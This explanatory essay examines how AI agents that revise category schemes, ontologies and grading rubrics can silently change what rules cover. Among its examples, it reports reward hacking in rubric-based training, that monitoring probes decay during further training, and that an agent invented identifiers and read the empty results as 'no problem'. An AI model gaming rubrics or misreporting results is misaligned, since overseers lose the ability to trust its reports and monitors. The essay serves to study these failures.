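# Keeping rules meaningful when AI agents revise the categories those rules refer to

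## What a rule loses when its categories change

Most rules and statistics depend on categories. A customs officer charges duty on "chocolate", a health ministry counts deaths from "septicemia", and a company's policy tells staff to report every "data exposure". Usually somebody other than the rule's author maintains the list of categories and decides what belongs in each. That person can change what the rule covers without editing its text. AI agents now build some of these lists and revise them as they work.

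In international trade, what a tariff commitment covers depends on how goods are classified. Governments negotiate tariffs using the Harmonized System (HS), the classification of traded goods that the World Customs Organization (WCO) maintains. *The Administration of the Vocabulary of International Trade* (2008) gives the example of a tariff commitment on the HS heading for chocolate. White chocolate falls under sugar confectionery, so the commitment does not cover it, though many people would expect it to. The WCO's *Harmonized System* lists heading 1806 as "Chocolate and other food preparations containing cocoa" and heading 1704 as "Sugar confectionery (including white chocolate), not containing cocoa".

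The boundary between headings 1704 and 1806 is finer than their wording suggests. The US customs ruling *Tariff Classification of white chocolate, officially called confectioner's coating* (1989) put a product with about 31 percent cocoa butter under 1704, so cocoa butter alone evidently does not count as cocoa. *The tariff classification of "blend of white chocolate and sweet chocolate"* (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, 2007) put a decorating paste under 1806 that had less cocoa butter but also contained 3 percent cocoa paste. A dictionary definition of "chocolate" would not have been enough to predict both results.

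Negotiators accept this dependence because a party that has agreed to a numbered heading cannot later claim that it understood "chocolate" differently. But if the WCO moved white chocolate to heading 1806, a promise about 1806 would extend to white chocolate unless someone corrected the promise.

### Schemes, editions and revisions

A category scheme is a set of categories, with definitions and assignment rules, that places every case in exactly one category. The UN Statistics Division's *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022) likewise recommends categories that do not overlap and that together cover the whole population. Many schemes end with an "other" category so that every case has a place. An edition is one dated, fixed state of a scheme. ICD-9 and ICD-10 are editions of the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health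 Organization's scheme for causes of death and illness. A revision is any change to a scheme's categories, definitions or assignment rules that can move cases from one category to another.

Here, a rule requires somebody to do something when a case falls in a particular category. A metric is a number computed from the cases in a category, such as a monthly count or a tonnage.

This definition of a revision does not quite match official practice. The UN Statistics Division calls for a new version of a classification when categories appear or disappear, or when a definition or even a label changes. Changes to explanatory notes, or to the lists of what a category includes and excludes, do not necessarily lead to a new version. For anyone relying on a rule, this is partly backwards, because a new exclusion can move many cases out of a category while a new label moves none.

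Software can be stricter. *EIO-Agents* (2026) describes a vocabulary for evaluating AI agents in which each of the 41 modules has an exact version number and a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Any change to what a term means therefore produces a new release. But a fingerprint of the text does not detect a change in who or what applies it. If a company replaces the model that does the sorting and keeps every definition the same, borderline cases may still change category.

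### Four kinds of change

FAO and the United Nations' *Guidelines on International Classifications for Agricultural Statistics* (2015) distinguishes four ways in which old categories can relate to new ones. (FAO is the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.)

The simplest category change is a one-to-one renaming. Between two versions of the UN's Central Product Classification, the code for apples changed from 01351 to 01341, but the category's contents stayed the same. In a split, one category becomes several, as when "wheat" divides into durum wheat and other wheat. In a merger, several categories become one, as when "chickens" and "guinea fowl" are combined.

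In a mixture, parts of several old categories recombine into new ones. Suppose the old scheme puts fresh cattle and buffalo meat in one category and frozen cattle and buffalo meat in another. The new scheme divides the same meat by animal, with one category for cattle and one for buffalo, so each new category includes meat from both old ones.

FAO and the United Nations caution that a mixture is easy to mistake for a split. Someone who traces only the fresh meat category forward sees it divide into two new categories. They must also trace the new categories back to see that frozen meat went into both.

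These four kinds cover changes in a scheme's structure and definitions. The guidelines mention that changes in how people apply a scheme can also matter, but omit them for simplicity. That omission is harder to justify when an AI system does the sorting.

### Totals for a metric, cases for a rule

When categories are revised, comparable totals are enough to keep a metric comparable, but a rule stays the same only if each case gets the same treatment as before.

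The agricultural guidelines deal with totals, which need only simple arithmetic when categories change. After a merger, the statistician adds the old figures, so 50,000 tons of chickens and 20,000 tons of guinea fowl become 70,000 tons of the combined category. After a split, the statistician needs a ratio. If the office records wheat under both schemes in one year and finds that 1,200,000 of 2,000,000 tons are durum, the ratio is 0.6. Multiplying another year's 1,800,000 tons of undivided wheat by that ratio gives an estimate of 1,080,000 tons of durum. The estimate assumes that durum's share was the same in both years, which may be roughly true and is often good enough for a time series.

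Suppose a new law requires an inspection of every durum shipment. The 60 percent ratio doesn't help the inspector, because each shipment is either subject to inspection or not, and the inspector has to know whether the one on the dock is durum.

The difference can be put exactly. Write *s*(*x*) for the category that the old scheme gives to a case *x*, and *s*′(*x*) for the category that the new scheme gives it. A rule applies to all cases whose old category belongs to some set *T*. The revision preserves the rule if there is a set *T*′ of new categories such that, for every case *x*,

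*s*(*x*) is in *T* exactly when *s*′(*x*) is in *T*′.

The requirement for a metric is weaker. The number of cases in *T* under the old scheme has to equal the number in *T*′ under the new one, or differ from it by a factor that somebody can estimate. The totals match whenever the condition on cases holds, but they can also match when it fails. If ten cases leave a category and ten others enter it, the count stays the same even though the rule now treats twenty cases differently.

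Splits and mergers affect old totals and old rules in opposite ways. Old totals are easy to convert to new categories after a merger but have to be estimated after a split. An old rule survives a split quite well. For example, a rule about wheat becomes a rule about durum wheat and other wheat, and covers the same grain. But a merger can leave a rule with no exact equivalent. Once chickens and guinea fowl share a category, whoever rewrites a rule about chickens alone must either extend it to guinea fowl or stop covering chickens. (An office that wanted to continue its old chicken series would have a problem too, but it could estimate the figures with a ratio.) A mixture of splits and mergers generally also leaves a rule with no exact equivalent, unless the rule covered all the old categories involved, as a rule about all cattle and buffalo meat would.

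Customs authorities make use of the fact that splitting a category is harmless. The Harmonized System (HS) puts white chocolate in a residual subheading, 1704.90, so a country that wants a separate duty on it has to add a finer level of its own. *HS Code1704.90* lists a separate national code for white chocolate in Japan's schedule. Rules that refer to the whole subheading still cover the same goods.

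A conversion between categories can be good enough for a metric but make a rule fail. FAO's old commodity list combined fresh and dried dates, and the list that replaced it separates them. FAO had no data recorded under both lists from which to compute a ratio, so it assigned the whole quantity to the category that fitted best. In its worked example, all 724,894 tons of dates that Algeria produced in 2011 are counted as fresh and none as dried. This is a defensible simplification for a long production series, especially with a note to warn users. But a duty on dried dates administered from the same table would never apply to dates from Algeria.

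One question in the UN Statistics Division's checklist for developing a classification is whether the category a unit receives will influence or determine administrative decisions about it. If it will, comparable totals are not enough.

### How AI systems come to revise categories

An AI system can change its categories by editing a stored scheme, regrouping data, or learning new internal concepts during retraining.

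Editing is the closest to what a statistical office does. The agent keeps its categories in a file or database and rewrites entries there. In *EvoOntology* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, an agent revises its own ontology, a stored account of the kinds of things and relations in its data. A reviewer can compare the old and new texts as long as somebody keeps the old one.

When a model groups records from scratch each time, fewer categories can be compared between one answer and the next. Suppose an analyst asks a model each month for the main customer complaints, and the model makes up its own headings each time. The categories may differ from last month's even though nobody decided to revise them. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) measured this variation by asking eight models identical questions about identical records up to ten times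 each. It defines theme churn as 1 − 2*M*/(*K*₁ + *K*₂), where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the numbers of themes in two answers and *M* is the number that match in meaning. Churn runs from 0, when every theme matches, to 1, when none does. On 100 records, Claude Fable 5 had the lowest churn of the models that met the paper's requirement for valid answers. Its score was 0.616, which means that two answers of five themes each would share about two themes.

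Some of this churn may be the same themes under different names. In a second set of runs with the same model and records, churn ranged from 0.36 to 0.81 depending on how strictly the researchers matched theme names, but it was lower with a stored scheme at every level of strictness. With the model held fixed (Claude Opus 4.8, 1,000 records), churn was 0.765 when the model grouped the records itself and 0.104 when it drew on saved themes and saved labels for each record. Bagal and colleagues note that they measured stability, not correctness, and that rebuilding the saved themes could bring the instability back.

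The order of the data can matter too. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4.1 labelled records one by one, either reusing an earlier label or inventing a new one, and the resulting groups depended on which records came first. The same paper indicates that some collections are hard to group consistently even with a better method, because they can be sorted equally well in more than one way. A set of insurance conversations, for example, can be sorted by underwriting task or by the type of business insured. A system that sorts by task in March and by type of business in April produces a mixture, as with the fresh and frozen meat.

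Grouping cases from scratch sometimes gives more consistent results. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) built a taxonomy of language models' reasoning patterns five times, and most of the themes appeared in at least four runs. This supports using the taxonomy as an overview, but it is weaker evidence that a rule based on it would apply consistently, since two taxonomies can share themes and still classify a borderline case differently.

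Retraining a model can change categories that nobody wrote down. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the internal states of a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, before and after it was trained as a chat assistant. The paper identifies concepts specific to the chat version, including one for false information and several for different grounds for refusing a request. It also shows that an earlier version of the technique mislabeled as new many concepts that the original model already had, so a list of "new" concepts needs checking. Replacing one model with another can change even more. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) looks for concepts that only one of two separately trained models has. It reports one for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives in Qwen3-8B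 and one for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

This problem directly affects safeguards that read a model's internal states. They usually do so with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one concept in those states. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, although the information they were meant to detect was still there. In *Represented but misread* (2026), by contrast, probes for text authorship lost little accuracy on the text itself when moved from a base model to its post-trained version. Post-training had mostly changed how the model used the information in its answer. The two papers cover different concepts and different training, so they do not establish a general rate of decay. Still, anyone who uses probes to monitor a model during training has to recalibrate them, as *Train the Model,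 Not the Reader* advises.

### The incident desk

In a constructed example, a company has an AI agent sort its incidents into three categories. "Data exposure" means that someone saw, or could have seen, protected data they had no right to see. "Access fault" means that an account or permission worked incorrectly without putting protected data at risk. Everything else is "other". A company rule requires every data exposure to go to a human within a day, and managers watch the monthly count.

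The agent then replaces the scheme. "External disclosure" now covers any information that reached someone outside the company by mistake. "Permission error" covers wrong access rights where nothing left the company. Everything else is still "other". The change is defensible because the new categories may well help the company see better which team should fix what.

The new categories group incidents differently from the old ones. A payroll folder left open to all staff for a week was classed as a data exposure and is now a permission error. A salary list left on an office printer was also classed as a data exposure but is now "other". A harmless draft brochure sent to the wrong supplier was classed as "other" and is now an external disclosure.

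The rule still refers to "data exposure". If software looks for that name among the agent's labels, it finds no match and sends nothing to anyone. If an administrator substitutes "external disclosure" because it sounds closest, the brochure goes to a human within a day, but the payroll folder does not. The monthly count might not show the change, because the added brochure offsets the missing payroll folder.

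## What AI agents revise and what they check before adopting a change

Anyone who has to keep the incident desk's rule working needs to know which parts of its scheme the agent can change and what test a change must pass before the agent starts using it. Two recent examples are data agents, language models that answer questions by querying databases and files. Both revise a stored ontology when their answers reveal problems with it, and they differ mainly in how they test a change before adopting it.

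### EvoOntology: an edit has to raise the score

Chong and colleagues divide EvoOntology's stored ontology into three layers. The content layer contains terms, their mappings to database fields, constraints on their use, and evidence from earlier queries. The schema layer determines what kinds of entries and relations the content layer may contain. The tool layer consists of two search functions and a short guide that the agent reads at the start of each session.

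An edit to any layer can change what a rule covers. Rewriting a term's constraints does so directly. Changing the search functions does so less obviously, because the definitions stay the same but the agent may find a different one and give a different answer. Changes to the tool layer, which includes the search functions, account for 57 percent of the total improvement from revision, compared with 34 percent for changes to content and 9 percent for changes to the schema. A complete inventory for the incident desk would therefore include the agent's instructions and search functions as well as its definitions of "data exposure" and "access fault".

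In some systems, the definitions also control what an agent can record. In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) turned chemistry ontologies into tools, and their agent could add structured facts to a database only through those tools. The agent does not revise the ontologies. If it did, deleting a category could leave it with no way to record a case in that category.

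In EvoOntology, revision begins with records of the agent's earlier attempts. A second agent looks for recurring patterns of success and failure and attributes each pattern to one layer. It then proposes an edit to that layer alone and states what the edit should achieve. Finally, the data agent answers the same validation questions *V* with the current ontology *L* and with the edited one *L*′, using the same model *m* and the same settings. The edit stays only if

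φ(*L*′, *V*; *m*) − φ(*L*, *V*; *m*) ≥ τ,

where φ is the agent's score and τ is a margin that the designers choose.

One accepted edit concerned a database of game cards. The first ontology directed the agent to the table of legal statuses, but it didn't explain the status values or say that a card can be banned in one game format and legal in another. The edit added a term, "Legality Status Code", and a constraint that a search for banned cards must filter by both status and format. Suppose a tournament organizer requires a review of every "banned card". Before the edit, an agent that ignored the format would have flagged cards banned in any format. After the edit, it flags fewer. The edit is almost certainly a correction, but the organizer would want to know that the rule now covers fewer cards.

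To measure the gains, the researchers divided each benchmark in half, built and revised the ontology on one half, froze it, and tested the agent on the other. Then they swapped the halves. The table gives the percentage scores on DDR-Bench, which here involves open-ended research on company filings, and BIRD, which involves turning questions into database queries.

| Model | DDR-Bench, no ontology | DDR-Bench, revised ontology | BIRD, no ontology | BIRD, revised ontology |
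|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.2 | 90.9 | 61.5 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 68.5 | 93.5 | 63.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5 | 81.3 | 61.9 | 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.0 | 92.3 | 67.5 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30.3 | 52.3 | 33.1 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 14.3 | 19.1 | 46.5 | 49.1 |

On a third benchmark, InsightBench, the average gain was only 1.9 points.

Part of these gains comes from having an ontology, and the rest comes from revising it. For the two GPT and two Claude models, the average DDR-Bench score was 69.5 without an ontology, 81.8 with the first version and 89.5 after revision. Revision helped only when the acceptance test was in place. When the researchers switched it off and let every proposed edit through, the final score was 78.3, lower than with an unrevised ontology.

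But it only measures whether the agent answers the validation questions better. Nothing in the formula refers to a rule or to the cases an old term covered. Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 validation questions right, and an edit fixes 15 wrong answers but spoils 5 correct ones. The score rises to 80, so the edit passes if the required margin is 10 points or less. If the five spoiled answers all concerned files left open inside the company, a whole class of incidents no longer falls under the incident desk's rule. If the validation set contains no questions about such files, the score doesn't measure how the edit affects them.

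The accepted scheme also depends on the model. Four models started from the same ontology and revised it separately. Any two of the resulting ontologies shared at most 62 percent of their combined terms. Some of the difference could be in names alone, so the researchers also gave each model the others' ontologies. Every model scored best with its own and at least 5.7 points lower with any other. A company that replaces its model and lets the new one continue revising should therefore expect different categories, even if the data and the acceptance test stay the same.

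### AgentOnto: some answers have to stay the same

*AgentOnto* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2027) describes a stricter test. Its ontology contains business entities and relationships, definitions of metrics, and mappings to the database. An update starts from confirmed feedback, which identifies the faulty entry, the change it needs and the evidence for the change. The agent edits a copy of the ontology and runs two groups of checks on it. Correction checks are requests whose outcome should change, and retention checks are requests whose outcome should stay the same. Each check states the expected decision (answer, ask for clarification, or report that the data cannot support the request) and, where the agent should answer, the expected result. If the copy fails, the agent keeps the old ontology.

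Retention checks come much closer to what a rule needs. At the incident desk, one check might require that a human be told within a day about the payroll folder that was open to all staff. The new scheme would fail that check even if it sorted many other incidents better. Under EvoOntology's test, gains on other incidents could have made up for that failure.

The researchers evaluated updating on 22 feedback events about US air quality data. They used three sets of 29 requests to test whether the agent corrected the problem, preserved earlier correct behavior, and applied the correction to related requests. AgentOnto handled every request correctly. An alternative that only supplied the feedback along with later requests reached about 89 to 90 percent on each set.

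The most useful result for anyone designing such checks comes from the control condition, in which nobody changed the ontology. The agent should have reproduced all 29 earlier correct results but reproduced only 22. Pan and colleagues attribute the other seven to the language model repeating its analysis and reaching different answers from the same definitions.

A failed retention check doesn't prove that the revision caused the failure. If each check has a 22 in 29 chance of passing and the checks are independent, an unrevised ontology would pass all ten checks in a set only about 6 percent of the time. Running the checks several times under the old scheme first is an obvious precaution, since it shows how often they fail without a revision. A single pass can also be luck. Even AgentOnto's 29 out of 29 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10 percent.

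Part of AgentOnto's stability probably comes from how it applies the ontology. The model writes a plan that refers to ontology entries, and the system checks the plan against the ontology before turning it into a database query. In a separate test on 606 requests, this procedure was 95.9 percent accurate, compared with 51.4 percent when the model received the same ontology as text and wrote the query itself. Testing a definition is more informative when the model improvises less in applying it.

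A deployment of AgentOnto at a consumer manufacturer provides a small example outside the laboratory. The system first passed 20 of 24 tasks, then passed all 24 after an update added a missing rule for calculating total share across price segments. The 20 tasks it had already passed in effect served as retention checks. But because the update changed how the system computes total share, figures from before the update may not be comparable with later ones.

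### Cases without a check

Retention checks cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. If a revision moves 2 percent of the cases under a rule, 29 checks on randomly chosen cases have about a 44 percent chance of including at least one of them.

People tend to write checks for familiar cases, which are often the ones a rule still covers after a revision. For example, a customer list emailed to a stranger was a "data exposure" under the incident desk's old scheme and is an "external disclosure" under the new one. If an administrator updates the rule to match and tests it with ten such emails, all ten will pass, even though the rule no longer covers the payroll folder.

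AgentOnto can also write its own checks. Before it handles real requests, it invents analysis tasks (two rounds of four in the experiments), and a separate model step reviews the outcomes. The system then derives correction and retention checks from the problems found. This takes little effort and probably catches many errors. But an agent that overlooks open internal folders when it revises a definition may well overlook them again when it writes the checks, unless an expert adds the missing case.

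A check for a rule also has to name an individual case and state what should happen to it. Counting the data exposures in March is not enough, because the total can stay the same while individual cases change category.

### Agents on different editions

A revision can pass every check and still cause trouble if only some agents adopt it. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a platform where several AI agents analyzed manufacturing data. Nothing kept the agents on the same version of the definitions, so one could use version 1 of the station hierarchy while another used version 2. They could also use different names for the same thing, such as "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" and "North Machining Area". Chethan observed these problems while testing the platform but does not report how often they led to wrong answers.

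Under the proposed remedy, all agents in a session share one version of the category definitions, each version is a dated snapshot that nobody can alter, and every result includes the number of the version used to produce it. For a rule that relies on these categories, the version number may be the most valuable of the three measures. Without it, an auditor who finds two similar incidents with different labels can't tell whether the agents disagreed or used different definitions.

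Chethan also tested what happens when an agent uses a name that the scheme does not contain. Qwen3-32B answered 72 questions about simulated plants in six industries. When it could enter any text as an identifier, it invented 31 identifiers, such as "BOND-1" for a bonding station whose real code was S4. Of those, 27 returned empty results, which the agent took to mean no data or no problem. When it had to choose from the identifiers in the ontology, it invented none.

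The incident desk has the same weakness, because a search for the old label that returns no results looks the same as a month without incidents. Rejecting unknown names with an error message would prevent this confusion.

A lookup would not detect a category that keeps its name but changes its contents. In Chethan's configurations, S4 is a bonding station in the aerospace plant and a tablet compression station in the pharmaceutical plant, and a lookup succeeds in both. The experiment did not test agents on mixed versions, so the support for the session rule comes from the platform observations and common sense.

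### Measuring taxonomy drift

Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, proposes measuring taxonomy drift, the proportion of fixed items whose category changes under a revision that is supposed to preserve what the categories are meant to capture. Each item is a prompt paired with a recorded response, so a change in a model's behavior after an update does not add to the drift. Reynolds has not yet applied the measure. The pilot study covers 54 responses to 18 prompts and involved no revision of the taxonomy.

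The overall proportion can understate or overstate how much a revision affects a rule. Suppose a company has 1,000 past incidents, of which 20 are data exposures. If a revision moves 10 of those 20 out of the rule's reach and changes nothing else, the drift is 1 percent, but the rule has lost half its cases. A harmless split, like that of wheat, counts as drift for every shipment. It therefore makes sense to also report the number of cases that enter or leave the rule's reach, relative to the number it covered before.

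Reynolds similarly recommends reporting drift separately for each of the three axes in that paper's taxonomy of test items: how to interpret an instruction, what authority is behind it, and where it appears (in an email or a tool result, for instance). Separate reporting shows whether a revision changed how evaluators interpret instructions or only how they classify the places where instructions appear.

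Any such figure also needs a baseline, given AgentOnto's results with an unchanged ontology. Classifying the items twice under the old scheme shows how many change category by chance. Classifying them under both the old and new schemes, which statisticians call bridge coding, then shows how many more change because of the revision.

Reading a revised definition doesn't show how many verdicts it will change, so an agent has to count them. Reynolds cites an experiment by Alloula and colleagues in which AI judges received modified definitions of safety. Applying these faithfully would have changed more than 15 percent of the judges' verdicts, but the judges changed only 5 percent on average, mostly keeping to the standards they had learned in training. A revision that looks drastic may therefore change few verdicts until the judge is replaced with a model that follows the text more closely.

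### Categories a model makes from the data

Many organizations use models to find categories in logs of conversations or incidents. When a model updates those categories for the next report, the usual test is how well they fit the new data.

*Agentic Clustering* (2026) describes several agents that sorted messages from bank customers. Their first taxonomy had three categories about PINs: forgotten PINs, blocked PINs, and setting up a PIN on a new card. An auditing agent noticed that customers who wanted to change a working PIN did not fit any category. It had been placing their messages in the nearest PIN category with low confidence. Another agent found 40 such messages, and the system added "Change existing PIN". The new taxonomy is better, but a bank that tracks "Set up a new PIN" may now see a drop because messages have moved to the new category, even though its customers are asking for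 the same things as before.

Whether older records are relabeled after a revision depends on the method and the budget. *Taxi* (2026), which builds taxonomies of AI agents' behavior for debugging, compares ways of assigning an agent's steps to categories. When a model assigns steps using written definitions, someone has to rerun it after each edit to those definitions. If the organization saves money by not rerunning it on older records, its database mixes labels from two editions under the same names.

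The instructions for updating categories can also favor new data over old. In *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025), the model receives a new batch of conversation summaries and the category table it made earlier. It has to produce mutually exclusive classes that can classify new data accurately and consistently. A model could meet those requirements and still move half of last month's conversations into different categories.

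In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a model derived a taxonomy of therapeutic techniques from 606 conversations. It started with 13 categories and still had 13 after 15 rounds of updates, while a score for how well they fit rose from 92 to 94 and then leveled off. This is good evidence that a taxonomy can stabilize under repeated updates. It is weaker evidence that a rule referring to those categories would keep its meaning, because members can move between categories even if the number of categories stays the same.

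Another approach is to tie the categories to a list that somebody else maintains. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) sorted conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, into tasks from O*NET, a US database of occupations. As a check, the researchers had a model group the conversations, then matched whole groups to O*NET tasks. The two methods gave similar results for many questions, such as which occupations use AI most. Because the check compares totals, it supports using such groups in statistics but does not show whether both methods would assign a given conversation to the same task.

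The methods behind a series of reports can change even when the categories stay the same. In its June 2026 report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) replaced seven-day samples with continuous sampling and introduced a classifier with more than 30 types of output. Anthropic rightly announces these changes at the start, but a reader who compares a percentage in this report with an earlier one still has to work out how much of the difference comes from the change in method.

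### Grading rubrics that change during training

A rubric is a list of criteria for sorting answers into better and worse. Developers use rubrics to train language models on tasks with no single correct answer, and in some recent methods a model rewrites the rubric during training. *EvoRubrics* (2026) explains that a fixed rubric can be so strict early in training that every answer gets a low score, which leaves the model nothing to learn from.

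Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, have one model both answer questions and write a rubric for each question. A smaller model, which stays the same throughout, grades the answers. Training alternates every 50 steps between improving the answers and improving the rubrics. A rubric *r* for a question *q* earns the reward

0.7 × [*J*(*q*, *r*, *a*⁺) − *J*(*q*, *r*, *a*⁻)] + 0.3 × *F*(*r*),

where *J* is the grader's score, *a*⁺ is the answer presumed better, *a*⁻ is the one presumed worse, and *F* is 1 if the rubric has the required format and 0 otherwise. A rubric therefore earns more the further apart it pushes the two answers. One way to get such a pair is to treat an answer from later in training as better than an earlier one. If training had made the answers worse in some respect, this could teach the model to write rubrics that reward the deterioration.

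The rubrics changed a great deal during training. Criteria that consisted only of a label fell from 21.9 to 0.3 percent, and criteria that contained a specific expected value rose from 6.9 to 19.3 percent. In mathematics, the trained rubrics put 80 percent of the weight on a single criterion with the expected answer, such as a maximum area of 144, which replaced checking a proof with checking a number. The resulting model averaged 69.3 percent on twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7 percent for one trained with rubrics from GPT-4.1, so the method worked as training. But if a company had decided to release the model once 90 percent of its answers counted as "good", a good answer might have required a sound argument early in training and mainly the right result later.

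A method for selecting criteria can undermine a rule by dropping criteria that every case currently meets. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write long research reports with citations. At each training step, another model compares several reports and proposes new criteria. The system then removes criteria on which all reports score the same and keeps those on which scores vary most. This makes sense for training, because a criterion that every report meets provides no signal. A fire inspector, however, should keep checking that exits are unlocked even if every building passed last year. *DR Tulu* also keeps an initial set of criteria throughout training, and a similar set would suit any requirement that must hold at the end as well as at the start.

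Fixed criteria protect only the qualities they mention. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, stronger graders did not solve reward hacking when the rubric left out important kinds of failure. Graders with the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

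*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists "criterion drift" among the risks of updating a rubric and a model together, along with feedback loops and dependence on the evaluator. Ordinary validation may not reveal this drift. *When Rubrics Backfire* found that natural-looking edits to a rubric could make an AI judge much less accurate on the kind of material it was meant to grade without reducing its benchmark performance.

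## Choosing how a rule refers to its categories

Checking whether a revision preserves a rule requires knowing what the rule refers to. A rule about "data exposures" might cover incidents that fit the scheme its author was using, incidents that fit today's scheme, or anything an ordinary employee would call a data exposure. The difference rarely matters until somebody revises the scheme, and by then the author may not be available to explain which meaning they intended.

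### Whether whale oil was fish oil

A New York law once required all fish oil sold in the state to pass an inspection and set a penalty of $25 for each barrel that had not. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818* describes how James Maurice, an inspector, tried to collect the penalty from Samuel Judd, who had bought three barrels of uninspected whale oil. Judd replied that whale oil was not fish oil.

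Naturalists supported Judd. Linnaeus had moved whales from the fishes to the mammals sixty years earlier, and Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history at Columbia, testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". Maurice's lawyers relied on scripture and on common usage, in which "fish oil" included whale oil. The jury took 15 minutes to decide for Maurice.

Judd's case rested on an expert category and Maurice's on ordinary meaning. The law also had a purpose, which was to protect the public from contaminated oil. That purpose favored inspecting whale oil if dealers could adulterate it as easily as cod oil, and exempting it if it was reliably pure, however zoologists or the public classified whales.

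Judd asked for a new trial. The judge delayed his answer because the legislature was considering a new bill, which in its final form limited inspection to fish liver oil. The judge took this as confirmation that the old law had covered whale oil, and he refused the request. The inference isn't very strong, because legislators sometimes reword a law to clarify what they always meant, not just to narrow one that was too broad.

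Mitchill kept his opinion, and in an 1820 letter reprinted in the Headliners Foundation's *Is the Whale a Fish?* (2018), he still hoped to settle the question. But being right about whales didn't make him right about the statute. Similarly, the incident desk agent's new category, "external disclosure", may be better for deciding which team should fix a problem and still not be what the reporting rule's author meant.

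### Four kinds of reference

An author can prevent this sort of dispute by choosing a kind of reference. A pinned reference names one edition of a scheme, and a following reference takes whichever edition is current. The author can also write criteria into the rule itself, or list decided cases that any later scheme must treat the same way. The incident rule looks like this in each form:

| Reference | What the company must report to a human within a day |
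|---|---|
| Pinned | Every "data exposure" under the desk's scheme of March 1 |
| Following | Every "data exposure" under the desk's current scheme |
| Criteria | Every incident in which someone saw, or could have seen, protected data they had no right to see |
| Decided cases | Under any scheme, incidents like the open payroll folder and the salary list on the printer, but not ones like the misdirected brochure |

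Let *s*(*x*, *e*) be the category that edition *e* gives to case *x*, and let *T* be the set of categories the rule names. A reference pinned to edition *e*₀ covers *x* when *s*(*x*, *e*₀) is in *T*, regardless of later revisions to the scheme. A following reference covers *x* at time *t* when *s*(*x*, *e*(*t*)) is in *T*, where *e*(*t*) is the edition current at that time. *T* stays the same while the cases in its categories change. If the new edition has no category with a name in *T*, a following reference covers nothing.

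A rule's author who writes only "data exposure" leaves someone else to decide which version of that category applies. Arizona's rule on rating injured workers used to name a medical manual without giving an edition. Berch recounts in *Gutierrez v. Industrial Commission of Arizona* that lawyers and judges used each new edition as it appeared, so they were citing the fourth edition under a rule written when the second was current. A program that looks up a label in the live database likewise uses the latest definition by default.

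ISO and IEC publish many international technical standards. Under Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives (2021), a reference with a date means that edition only, and a reference without one means the latest edition, including any amendments. A standard that cites a particular clause or table has to give the date, since a later edition may renumber it. Authors may omit the date only if they can accept every future change to the document they cite. That condition is demanding, and it is a good one to apply to any reference that follows later revisions.

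### A following reference gives away part of the rule

Pennsylvania's workers' compensation law contained a following reference for about twenty years. Doctors had to rate an injured worker's permanent impairment as a percentage, using "the most recent edition" of the American Medical Association's *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*. The law presumed that a worker rated at 50 percent or more was totally disabled, while benefits for anyone rated lower could end after 500 weeks. The fourth edition was current when legislators passed the law in 1996. Mary Ann Protz hurt her knee at work in 2007, and a doctor rated her at 10 percent under the sixth edition.

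The Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the provision in 2017 in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board*. Legislators may delegate the details of a law, but they must make the basic policy choices and set standards that restrain whoever fills in the rest. The court found no such standards here. The association could have written a formula that put nearly every worker above 50 percent, or nearly none, and it could have issued a new edition every ten years or every ten weeks. It didn't have to hold hearings, accept comments or explain its methods. Langham (2017), in *Pennsylvania High Court Magnifies Protz*, quotes the court's objection to adopting later changes "sight unseen" without criteria to guide the people who make them.

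Protz's employer argued that the legislature had made a policy choice to use up-to-date medicine. The court replied that this argument would excuse any delegation, because a legislature that delegates has always decided to do so. It also doubted that the manual contained only medical knowledge, since rating an impairment involves value judgments.

This doubt seems to me the crux of the dispute, though courts elsewhere have put the weight on other points.

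A new edition can change both the medicine and the value judgments while the legal threshold stays at 50 percent. Jesus Gutierrez, a framer in Arizona, hurt his back in 2007. One doctor used the fifth edition and rated him at 5 percent. Another assessed the same injury using the sixth, which gives no rating for a nerve-root problem that has resolved, and found no ratable impairment.

Arizona's rule also referred to the "most recent edition", but the state's supreme court upheld it in 2011. Under the rule, doctors "should" use the manual "if applicable", so they could depart from it. Berch concluded that such an advisory standard does not transfer legislative power. The opinion also gives a practical argument for following references. With a pinned reference, a doctor would have to find out when the rule took effect, look up which edition was current then, and perhaps rely on outdated medicine.

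Other authorities have also accepted following references. WorkCompWriter's *As to AMA Guides, is There an Alternative to Protz?* (2021) lists Louisiana and Wyoming among the states that use the latest edition of the AMA Guides. It also reports that New Mexico's supreme court found no improper delegation, and that a federal review board upheld similar wording in the law that covers longshore workers. Objections to delegation rarely succeed at the federal level. Wecht (2023), the justice who wrote the Pennsylvania opinion, cites an observation that the US Supreme Court last struck down a statute on this ground in 1935.

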